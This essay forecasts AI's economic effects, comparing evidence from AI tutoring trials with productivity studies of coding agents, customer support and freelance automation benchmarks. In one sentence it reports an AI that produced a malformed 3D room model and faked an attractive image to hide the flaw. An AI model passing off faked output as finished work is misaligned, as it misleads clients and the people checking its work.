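In the 2023 talk where he made his two-sigma promise, Khan said that AI was about to bring probably the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen. In April 2026 he told the education news site Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event". "They just didn't use it much," he said in the interview, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

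Two sigma is 24 times the second-year effect in Tennessee and 14 times the effect of a full year of participation. Khan set no deadline, so the prediction could still come true, but as a forecast of the first three years it failed badly. The forecast of 0.15 SD was also too high, at about twice the effect in Hamilton County. Part of that error may be because many students in the comparison group were using other maths software.

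Khan compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help. He said most students won't ask. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, added that students aren't good at asking questions. The message data from Tennessee fit both explanations.

In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan responded to some readers who had taken his remarks to mean that AI tutoring had failed. He wrote that he had been talking about the first version of Khanmigo, which hadn't changed learning as much as he and others had hoped, and that Khan Academy's practice platform works. The Tennessee trial gives some support to both points. Khan also wrote that Khanmigo behaved like a human tutor for students who engaged with it, but this describes the conversations, not what students learned from them.

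Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo so that students don't have to ask for help. It now appears during practice and prompts them to explain how they reached an answer. The organisation planned to give the new version to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026. It reports "promising early findings" on whether students can solve the next problem by themselves, but gives no figures.

In an earlier, smaller change on 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically shortly after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change afterwards in how often students wrote to it, including after mistakes. This doesn't show that the full redesign will fail, because opening a chat window is a much weaker prompt than asking a student about their work.

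The closest test of the new approach is the one-period experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues in the same district, in which the AI tutor popped up without students asking for it. Students with the tutor spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each question in the first exercise and completed about one question fewer. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right, which may explain their slight advantage a week later. The comparison group had no AI tutor, so the experiment can't show how much the automatic start contributed. Until someone compares the old and new versions of Khanmigo directly, a forecaster should keep the return at 0.0078 SD per hour and raise the forecast only if usage logs show that students are practising more.

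## Comparing tutoring with measured gains from AI in other work

Tutoring gains shrank as researchers moved from narrow tests to broad ones and from small trials to whole districts. Gains from AI at work might shrink similarly from a single task to a job, a firm and an economy. Most of the good evidence comes from software development, because developers use systems that log their work. Developers save small changes as "commits" and bundle them into a "pull request", which colleagues review before the code joins the main project. A "release" is a finished version for users.

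### From one coding task to whole jobs

The best-known result comes from an experiment with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and randomly chose which of them got Copilot (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those without it. This is a 55.8% reduction in time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), or a speedup of about 2.3 times.

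The task resembled a narrow test. It was short and self-contained, the programmers could see the twelve automatic checks their code had to pass, and they earned more for working faster. The averages also leave out the 25 people who didn't finish.

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later study of a broader group of developers found a smaller gain. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a Google trial in which engineers with AI were about 21% faster at a more complex task.

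*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest set of field trials, which covered ordinary work over several months. These randomised trials of Copilot took place in 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimated increase was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the electronics manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

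*Vibe Coding* describes 26% as roughly half of the earlier figure, but the earlier figure is a reduction in time and 26% is an increase in output. A programmer who needs 55.8% less time can do 126% more in an hour. On that basis the gain fell from 126% to 26%, or by about four-fifths. Part of the fall occurred because developers also spend part of their week in meetings, planning and reviewing, which Copilot did little to speed up.

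Low use reduced the gain further, as it did with AI tutors. Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried Copilot, although it was free to them and worked inside their usual software. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. If 65% of developers used it and the rest gained nothing, the average gain among all developers offered it was about 17%.

This correction matters much less for coding today. In a survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily by 2026. Developers took up AI because it finished work they had to do anyway, whereas a student can usually ignore a tutor without any consequence that day.

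Cui and colleagues also report a trial left out of their main average. Accenture abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants, and the researchers had to guess who had used Copilot. They estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, but the estimate is so uncertain that it is also compatible with a large gain. Including the trial lowers the average gain from 26% to 21%.

The most informative early study outside programming is of customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents as a software company gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies to customers. In the November 2024 version, agents with the AI resolved 15% more issues an hour. The company didn't randomise who got the AI first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers thousands of people doing their normal jobs.

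The less experienced and less skilled support agents resolved about 30% more issues an hour. The best agents became only slightly faster, and their work quality fell a little. In the Sierra Leone tutoring trial, by contrast, students who started ahead gained most. A support agent can send a good suggested reply without fully understanding it, whereas a student has to understand an explanation to benefit from it.

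Brynjolfsson and colleagues could also measure how agents performed without the AI, because it sometimes broke down. During these outages, agents were still more productive than before they had the AI. The gains were larger among those who had used it for longer, and especially among those who had followed its suggestions closely. By contrast, the Turkish students with plain GPT-4 did worse once they lost it. One possible reason is that the agents saw the suggested reply in the middle of a real conversation and remained responsible for what they sent.

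### Developers who expected to be faster

None of these results prepared forecasters for METR's trial of early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

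Listing the tasks first avoids a problem with counting pull requests or lines of code. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting up the work, even if nobody gets more done.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
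| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been small. But even the low end is far from what anyone predicted, and after finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time.

People sometimes underestimate their gains too. The programmers in the 2022 experiment guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, which was too low. A forecaster therefore can't correct self-reports by cutting them all by the same proportion.

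The comparison group explains some of the gap between the two experiments' results. Copilot's users wrote a small program from scratch, while METR's developers worked on code they already knew extremely well, so they had less to gain from help. In RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor, the comparison schools likewise already taught a full algebra course. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown in METR's experiment, found evidence for five, and warned that later tools might speed up the same developers.

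METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original ten (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but regards these results as very weak evidence of how much faster.

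The experiment failed mainly because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Others held back tasks, with 30% to 50% of those surveyed saying they had left out some they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

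Keen students tend to make tutoring software look more effective than it is. In METR's second experiment, the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI stayed out, which probably made AI look less effective. Comparing volunteers can therefore bias a result in either direction, so a forecaster has to ask who is missing from the study and why.

METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, surveys and records of how people use AI. Each has a drawback. Fixed tasks, for example, would be artificial, as they were in the web-server experiment. Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI would stop them from holding back tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part.

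Surveys are less reliable than trials, though easier to run. In METR's survey of May 2026, technical workers said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### More code and more software

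By 2026, developers with AI were producing far more code than in the Copilot trials, but the increase in code doesn't show how much more finished software they produced. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and measured their output at each stage. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

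| Output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and they may have done so just as they were becoming busier. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits rose briefly after developers adopted either one. The lasting gain was zero for one product and 23% for the other, compared with 109% for the AI agents that work alongside a developer. So this timing may account for some of the AI effect, but not most of it.

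Releases rose by 30%, a sixth of the 180% rise in commits. This looks similar to the drop in Cognitive Tutor's effect, which was two-thirds smaller on standardised tests than on narrow ones, but the causes are different. Standardised tests cover material that the tutor never taught, whereas a release has to wait for people to review the code, fix problems and decide what to publish, so writing code faster leaves more work waiting at those steps.

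The share of the productivity gain lost between writing code and releasing software could shrink. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete helped only with writing code, while newer agents also helped with later stages such as preparing pull requests. If AI does more of the reviewing, a larger share of the gain will reach users. Nothing similar happens in tutoring, because students have to take the broad test themselves, however good the software is.

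The number of app releases doesn't measure value to users either. Releases rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but a growing share of the new apps found almost no audience. MIT Sloan notes that downloads and reviews did not rise to match. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which could have improved without any new app appearing.

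He and colleagues studied one such company, a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave immediate gains of about 14% and 18%. Neither was significant at the 5% level, but the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Heavy users gained the most and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive developers chose to use AI more.

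The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. But the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers may have missed more mistakes because they were checking less carefully, so the flat reversal rate is only modest evidence that quality held up.

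Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The result for older projects is closer to METR's trial, in which experienced developers worked on large, mature projects. A firm with mostly old code should expect less than the headline doubling.

The company also differs from the large tutoring programmes, which often delivered too few hours. It gave its whole engineering department the tools and paid for unlimited use. The gain grew as developers used the tools more, and monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues therefore treat the company's results as an upper bound for the industry.

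The companies that build AI report still larger increases in code. Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that coding is only part of the job, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Using several economic models, he estimates that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could achieve. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

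### Growth that tutoring can't predict

So far the tools have mostly helped people with their work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do a whole job by itself. It uses 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, such as animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where they judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

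In October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The best score had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A forecaster shouldn't credit all of the growth in scores to better models, because the test setup also contributed. For the mid-2026 results, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, professional software and a budget of $50 or $150 per project. They also added a second AI that criticised the first one's work until it improved. A company could set up its agents the same way, so the higher scores still reflect what AI can now deliver.

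The 41.3% automation rate applies only to the kinds of freelance work in the index, which leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to a client, and some kinds of programming. Buyers also have to find out which deliveries are good. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety overstated the success rates of two new models by a factor of two to three. In one project, an AI made a malformed 3D model of a room and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it, which would have been easy to miss. Checking the work can therefore take skilled human time, just as reviewing code does.

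In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings.

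In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users, so a single average for "AI research" would have been badly wrong for both.

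These three sources use different standards, so their percentages don't contradict each other. A client may accept a $200 animation that is good enough, while Epoch AI asked for work it would publish under its own name. The choice of standard affects these percentages much as the choice of test affects the measured gains from tutoring.

The speed of AI's improvement has no counterpart in tutoring. A base rate is useful when the next case will resemble past ones, and for tutoring this has been roughly true for forty years. Reviews found an average effect of human tutoring of 0.3 to 0.4 SD in 1982 and 0.29 SD in 2024. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, a forecast that averaged the best scores from October 2025 and mid-2026 would have been about 9% for November, less than a quarter of the actual result.

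Measured gains from AI tutoring change slowly as models improve because students still have to do the learning. A better model can explain fractions more clearly, but it can't practise them for the student. The effects were nearly the same in the Nigeria and Sierra Leone trials, even though the Sierra Leone trial used much newer models. When AI does the task itself, a better model directly improves the result.

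A trend is therefore a better starting point than an average for forecasting what AI can do. Because percentages can't rise past 100, it helps to convert them to odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds of success on the index rose about sevenfold in the eight months to mid-2026 and nearly fourfold in the next five, doubling roughly every three months in both periods. Three scores from changing test conditions are weak evidence for a trend, and the remaining projects may be harder, but a forecaster still needs a reason to expect no further growth.

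### From firms to economies

Economists' forecasts for whole economies mostly date from before this rise in capability. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT predicted that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks. He took the saving on labour to be 27%, the average from two early studies, one of them an earlier version of the customer support paper. With labour making up 57% of costs, the gain is:

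0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework in *AI and Growth* (2024) but interpreted the evidence differently. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, the low end adds up to about the same as Acemoglu's forecast, and the median to about 7%. The 2025 estimate for Claude is higher still, at around 17%, though METR thought it was probably too high.

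The forecasts differ so much because they multiply uncertain inputs, so small changes compound. Doubling both Acemoglu's share of tasks and his labour saving would quadruple the result to 2.8%. His labour saving came from AI assistants that people used no later than early 2023, and his share of profitable tasks came from a study of computer vision, so neither estimate accounted for agents that finish whole projects. But what AI could do is a poor guide to how people use it. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics jobs, and contrasts it with the narrower range of tasks people actually use Claude for.

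The best evidence on ordinary workers comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out an average change of more than about 2%.

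That saving is much smaller than the 15% to 50% that Demirer and colleagues give as typical of studies of particular tasks. As in tutoring, the average falls when it includes everything people do rather than only the tasks the tool is good at. But the Danish data end in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, and pay is an imperfect measure of output because an employer can benefit from faster work without raising wages.

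By November 2026, AI was affecting the American economy mainly through construction and share prices. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small relative to the boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the spending that came from higher share prices raises the total to about 0.6%. Furman described the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large".

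Furman's 0.6% is close to Acemoglu's 0.7%, but they measure different things. Furman counted what people spent because of the AI boom, and that spending would raise GDP for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Acemoglu forecast how much more the economy could produce with the same labour and capital. Furman's figure therefore doesn't confirm Acemoglu's.

Productivity gains may still grow, although the figures so far are weak. He and colleagues point out that spending on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s paid off only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff. The software company took ten months to double its pull requests, even with pressure from senior management and no limit on spending, so most firms will probably take longer.

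National statistics can test only some of the forecasts. Acemoglu's forecast implies less than 0.1% of extra productivity a year, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Aghion and Bunel's median forecast implies about 2% over three years, which economists should be able to detect if AI is the cause.

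## Building a forecast for another kind of work

The tutoring evidence gave a forecaster a starting point and several corrections to it. For another kind of work, the forecaster needs a new starting point and has to decide which corrections still apply.

### Forecasting from similar cases

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) distinguishes two ways of making a forecast. The inside view builds it from the details of the case, such as the plan and the progress so far. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. The paper's example is a group, including Kahneman, that was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, had given an estimate in that range but, when asked about similar groups, recalled that about 40% had given up and none had finished in under seven years. The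 group took eight more years to finish.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the spread of their results, and moves the estimate for the new project away from the middle of that spread only for a good reason. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost on average about 45% more than planned and carried about half the expected passengers.

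A forecaster could group a coding agent with tutoring software, earlier office software, or machines that replaced workers, and each grouping would lead to a different forecast.

Once the forecaster has chosen a class, it helps to ask several people for an estimate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked experts to forecast the results of an experiment that tried 15 ways of motivating people to work at a task. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field didn't predict who would be accurate, so a forecaster gains more from averaging several independent estimates than from finding the most eminent expert.

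Averaging forecasts removes only the errors that differ between forecasters. Before METR's trial of early 2025, economists and machine learning experts both expected AI to cut developers' time by nearly 40%, but developers took 19% longer with AI. Any average of those forecasts would still have predicted a large time saving.

### The case for keeping the corrections

Evidence for AI at work has many of the same weaknesses as evidence for AI tutors. Demonstrations tend to use narrow measures. Copilot cut the time for a self-contained coding task by 55.8%, but in field trials its users completed only 26% more pull requests. Counting lines of code can also exaggerate a gain. In METR's early trial, according to Kwa, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, but didn't finish tasks any faster.

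Early adopters also differ from other workers. At the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, He and colleagues found that early adopters had been submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they used AI.

Access to AI doesn't guarantee that people will use it, at work or in schools. At the same company, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing.

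Finally, steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier level but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

The economist Charles Jones extends this argument to the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up a lot only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

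### The case against

The best reason to discard the tutoring numbers is that students have to do the learning themselves, whereas AI can do other kinds of work for people. A company that receives a finished translation doesn't need anyone to learn the language. Low motivation also matters less, because a program that translates every incoming document will run whether or not anyone feels like using it.

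A second objection is that AI models improve quickly, while the measured effect of tutoring has hardly changed in forty years. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%, and that adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total to 140%. Epoch AI looked at 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had AI judges estimate how long their work would have taken unaided. Contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided on 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, because people build different things when building takes less effort. Still, a forecaster who used only studies from 2022 would have missed most of this growth.

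But a better model doesn't always lead to more finished work. On 12 June 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to a model that scored 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these developers. Access to the stronger model raised the share of their pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. In a separate comparison of six model upgrades, developers who switched to the newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but that difference wasn't significant either.

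Hua's measure leaves little room for improvement. Developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests before the upgrades, and in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request had also merged it in 95% of cases. A stronger model could have helped them do harder or more valuable work without changing either number. The study is therefore modest evidence that an upgrade adds little, and it doesn't contradict the large gains from switching to a different kind of tool, such as from autocomplete to agents.

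Competition could also make effects at work grow with scale. A firm that pays for a useless tool loses money and can cancel the contract, so the tools that survive should be better than the average tool in a trial. Schools get weaker signals about which tools work, because test scores arrive once a year and depend on many other things.

That argument works only if firms can tell which tools fail. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down, and their employers would probably have believed them. Firms will probably notice failures sooner in work with a clear result, such as the number of customer problems solved, than in work where activity can be mistaken for output.

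A last objection is that an effect in standard deviations doesn't correspond to a fixed change in output. A gain of 0.15 SD is worth 7.5% more output if the standard deviation of output among a firm's workers is 50% of the average, but only 1.5% more if it is 10% of the average. It therefore makes no sense to subtract a tutoring discount of 0.1 SD from a forecast of 30% more output.

Despite these objections, forecasters still need to ask about the measure, the users, the amount of use and the remaining steps. But the size of each correction has to come from studies of the work in question. For example, the two-thirds fall between narrow and standardised tests is a finding about learning, so it can't be used to correct a forecast for translation or code.

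### Sorting work by what is left for a person

How much of the tutoring evidence carries over depends on what a person still has to do once the AI has done its part:

| What a person must still do | Example | Where to start the forecast | Tutoring corrections to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | Trainees taking a course with an AI tutor | The tutoring record | All of them |
| Decide | Support agents choosing whether to send a suggested reply | Field trials of people doing the job with and without AI | Selected users, low use, weak comparison groups |
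| Check | Developers reviewing an agent's code | The share of working time affected and the speedup on it | Narrow measures, selected users, low use |
| Almost nothing | Routine work that the AI completes and delivers | The latest success rate and its trend | Narrow measures, if the test jobs are easier than the real ones |

Many jobs fall into more than one row. A junior developer who uses an agent delivers code for this month's release and is also supposed to learn to review code alone within a few years. The agent could raise the developer's output now and slow that learning, so the firm needs a forecast for each.

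A kind of work can also move down the table as AI improves. Developers who once accepted suggestions line by line now check whole pull requests. The forecaster should classify the work by what people will be doing on the date being forecast.

### The time-share formula

For work that a person still has to direct or check, a simple formula turns a speedup on some tasks into a speedup for the whole job. Let *p* be the share of working time that the AI affects and *s* the speedup on that share:

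overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, so *p* is 0.3. If AI cuts that time by 55.8%, as in the Copilot experiment, *s* is about 2.26 and the 12 hours become 5.3. The other 28 hours don't change, so the week's work takes 33.3 hours and the overall speedup is 40 ÷ 33.3, or about 1.20. Even if the code took no time, the developer would still need 28 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 40 ÷ 28, or about 1.43.

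Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The table applies it to developers:

| Share of time affected (*p*) | Tasks take 55.8% less time | Tasks are 10 times as fast | Tasks take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.53 | 1.42 | 1.91 | 2.13 |
| 0.80 | 1.81 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
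| 0.95 | 2.13 | 6.90 | 20.00 |

Vendors usually advertise *s*, but *p* often matters more. When *p* is 0.3, improving the tool from 10 times as fast to infinitely fast raises the overall speedup only from 1.37 to 1.43. Extending the original tool from 30% of the job to 53% raises the overall speedup to 1.91.

Estimates of *p* vary widely. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers, who spent about 11% of their week coding, 9% debugging and 12% in meetings and other communication. Only 8% of invited developers responded, and a security drive under way at Microsoft may have changed their routine. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers reported spending 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests, or 53% in total.

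Estimates of how much time developers spend coding vary partly because definitions of coding differ. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys that put active coding at 11% to 16% of the week, and a study that puts coding above 60% when it includes related work such as debugging. A forecaster should therefore list the tasks the tool can do and ask the firm's own developers how long they spend on each.

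The share *p* rises as AI takes over more steps, as it did when agents began to debug and test code as well as write it. The same increase in *p* raises the maximum speedup more when *p* is already high. Increasing *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the maximum from 1.11 to 1.25, but increasing it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10. Measured gains could therefore stay small for years and then grow quickly, unless the last steps are the hardest to automate.

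Jones and his critics disagree largely about how fast *p* will rise. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever tasks economic growth requires. The post attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to robots, which Bayesian Investor expects to match people at general physical work around the end of the decade. Jones's slower scenario implies that this will happen in the 2040s or later. Both positions are consistent with the formula, and progress in robotics over the next few years will be better evidence of which is right than another coding benchmark.

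### When people change what they do

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But they do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, so the formula usually understates the gain in value. Suppose AI lets the engineer in METR's example, who splits the day between documents and code, write code five times as fast instead of twice as fast. The formula gives the gain on the old mix of work, which is 67%, but the gain is 124% in value and 200% on the new mix.

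Kwa uses a more general formula that covers both cases:

overall speedup = (*p* × *s*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *p*)^(1 ÷ (*σ* − 1))

Here *σ* measures how easily extra output from the faster tasks can make up for a shortage of the others. If *σ* is 0, the extra output can't make up for the shortage, and the result is the time-share formula. As *σ* approaches 1, the result approaches *s* to the power *p*. The choice of *σ* matters little for modest speedups. With *p* at 0.3 and *s* at 2.26, the two formulas give 1.20 and 1.28, but with *p* at 0.5 and *s* at 8, they give 1.78 and 2.83.

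Kwa argues that Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in code rules out the possibility that its researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they did, and had spent half their time coding, their code output could at most have doubled. But some of the extra code may be worth little. Kwa has seen METR staff build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing how the parts of a project depend on each other. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

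Demirer and colleagues found much less flexibility between the stages of software production (*σ* = 0.25). In their model, if the output of one stage accounts for half the value of the next, an unlimited supply of code raises the next stage's output by only 26%. The time-share formula allows output to double when *p* is 0.5. Their limit is lower because they hold human effort at the later stage fixed. A firm that moves developers from writing code to reviewing it should gain more than 26%.

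### When the AI does the whole job

For work that the AI delivers complete, the forecaster needs a success rate and the cost of checking. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, checking the AI's version takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *a*. If a person redoes every failure from scratch, then:

overall speedup = *T* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *a*) × *T*)

The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours. If checking takes one hour, the index's success rate of 2.5% in October 2025 gives a speedup of 0.94, so trying the AI first would have wasted time. The 15.8% rate of mid-2026 gives 1.08, and November's 41.3% gives 1.48. At 80%, the speedup would be about 3.5.

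The calculation assumes that a check takes one hour, but a careful check of some projects would take longer. It also assumes that the checker never accepts bad work and that failed attempts contain nothing useful. A buyer who can tell in advance which jobs the AI will do well would save more time by sending it only those jobs.

### Forecast 1: an AI tutor for every middle school in a state

Suppose a US state buys an AI maths tutor for every public middle school, and the vendor promises that students will learn twice as fast. If students normally gain about 0.3 SD in a year, the vendor is promising an extra 0.3 SD. The forecast is for the effect of being assigned the tutor on state maths test scores after one full school year.

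The state doesn't require schools to set aside time for the tutor, so schools will use it very differently. The forecast rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of students in schools with supervised sessions | 25% | Judgement |
| Practice in those schools | 10.8 hours a year | Second year of the Khanmigo trial |
| Practice in other schools | 4 hours a year | Judgement, since classes in districts that chose to buy Khan Academy averaged 6.6 |
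| Gain per hour in supervised sessions | 0.0078 SD | Khanmigo trial |
| Gain per hour elsewhere | 0.0047 SD | Three-year study of Khan Academy |

Multiplying use by the gain per hour gives:

(0.25 × 10.8 × 0.0078) + (0.75 × 4 × 0.0047) ≈ 0.035 SD

That is about a ninth of the vendor's promise, equivalent to learning 1.1 times as fast. The average practice time is 5.7 hours, the same as in the first year of Oreopoulos and Low's trial, when the estimated effect was 0.020 SD. The forecast is a little higher than that because the per-hour figure for supervised sessions comes from the trial's better second year.

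A reasonable 80% interval is −0.02 to 0.12 SD. If 60% of students had supervised sessions and practised for the recommended 18 hours, and the rest practised for 6.6 hours, the gain would be about 0.10 SD. The upper end is a little higher than that because the gain per hour is uncertain. The lower end is below zero because a tutor that gives away answers, or takes time from better lessons, could lower scores.

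The forecast should change with new evidence, starting with usage logs, which the state can have within weeks. If the logs indicate 15 hours of practice a year instead of 5.7, the forecast rises to between 0.07 and 0.12 SD, depending on supervision. If most schools never open the program, the forecast falls almost to zero. State exam results from the Khanmigo trial would also help, as would a trial of the same practice program with and without its AI tutor.

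A state could also learn a lot from its own rollout. If it can't start every school at once, it can choose by lottery which schools go first and compare their scores with those of the schools still waiting.

### Forecast 2: an AI agent at a software firm

Suppose a firm gives a coding agent to all 200 of its developers, who already use autocomplete. Half the firm's code is old and half is new. The agent's vendor says that developers finish tasks five times as fast with it. The forecast is for the finished work each developer delivers to customers after a year, compared with what they would have delivered using only autocomplete.

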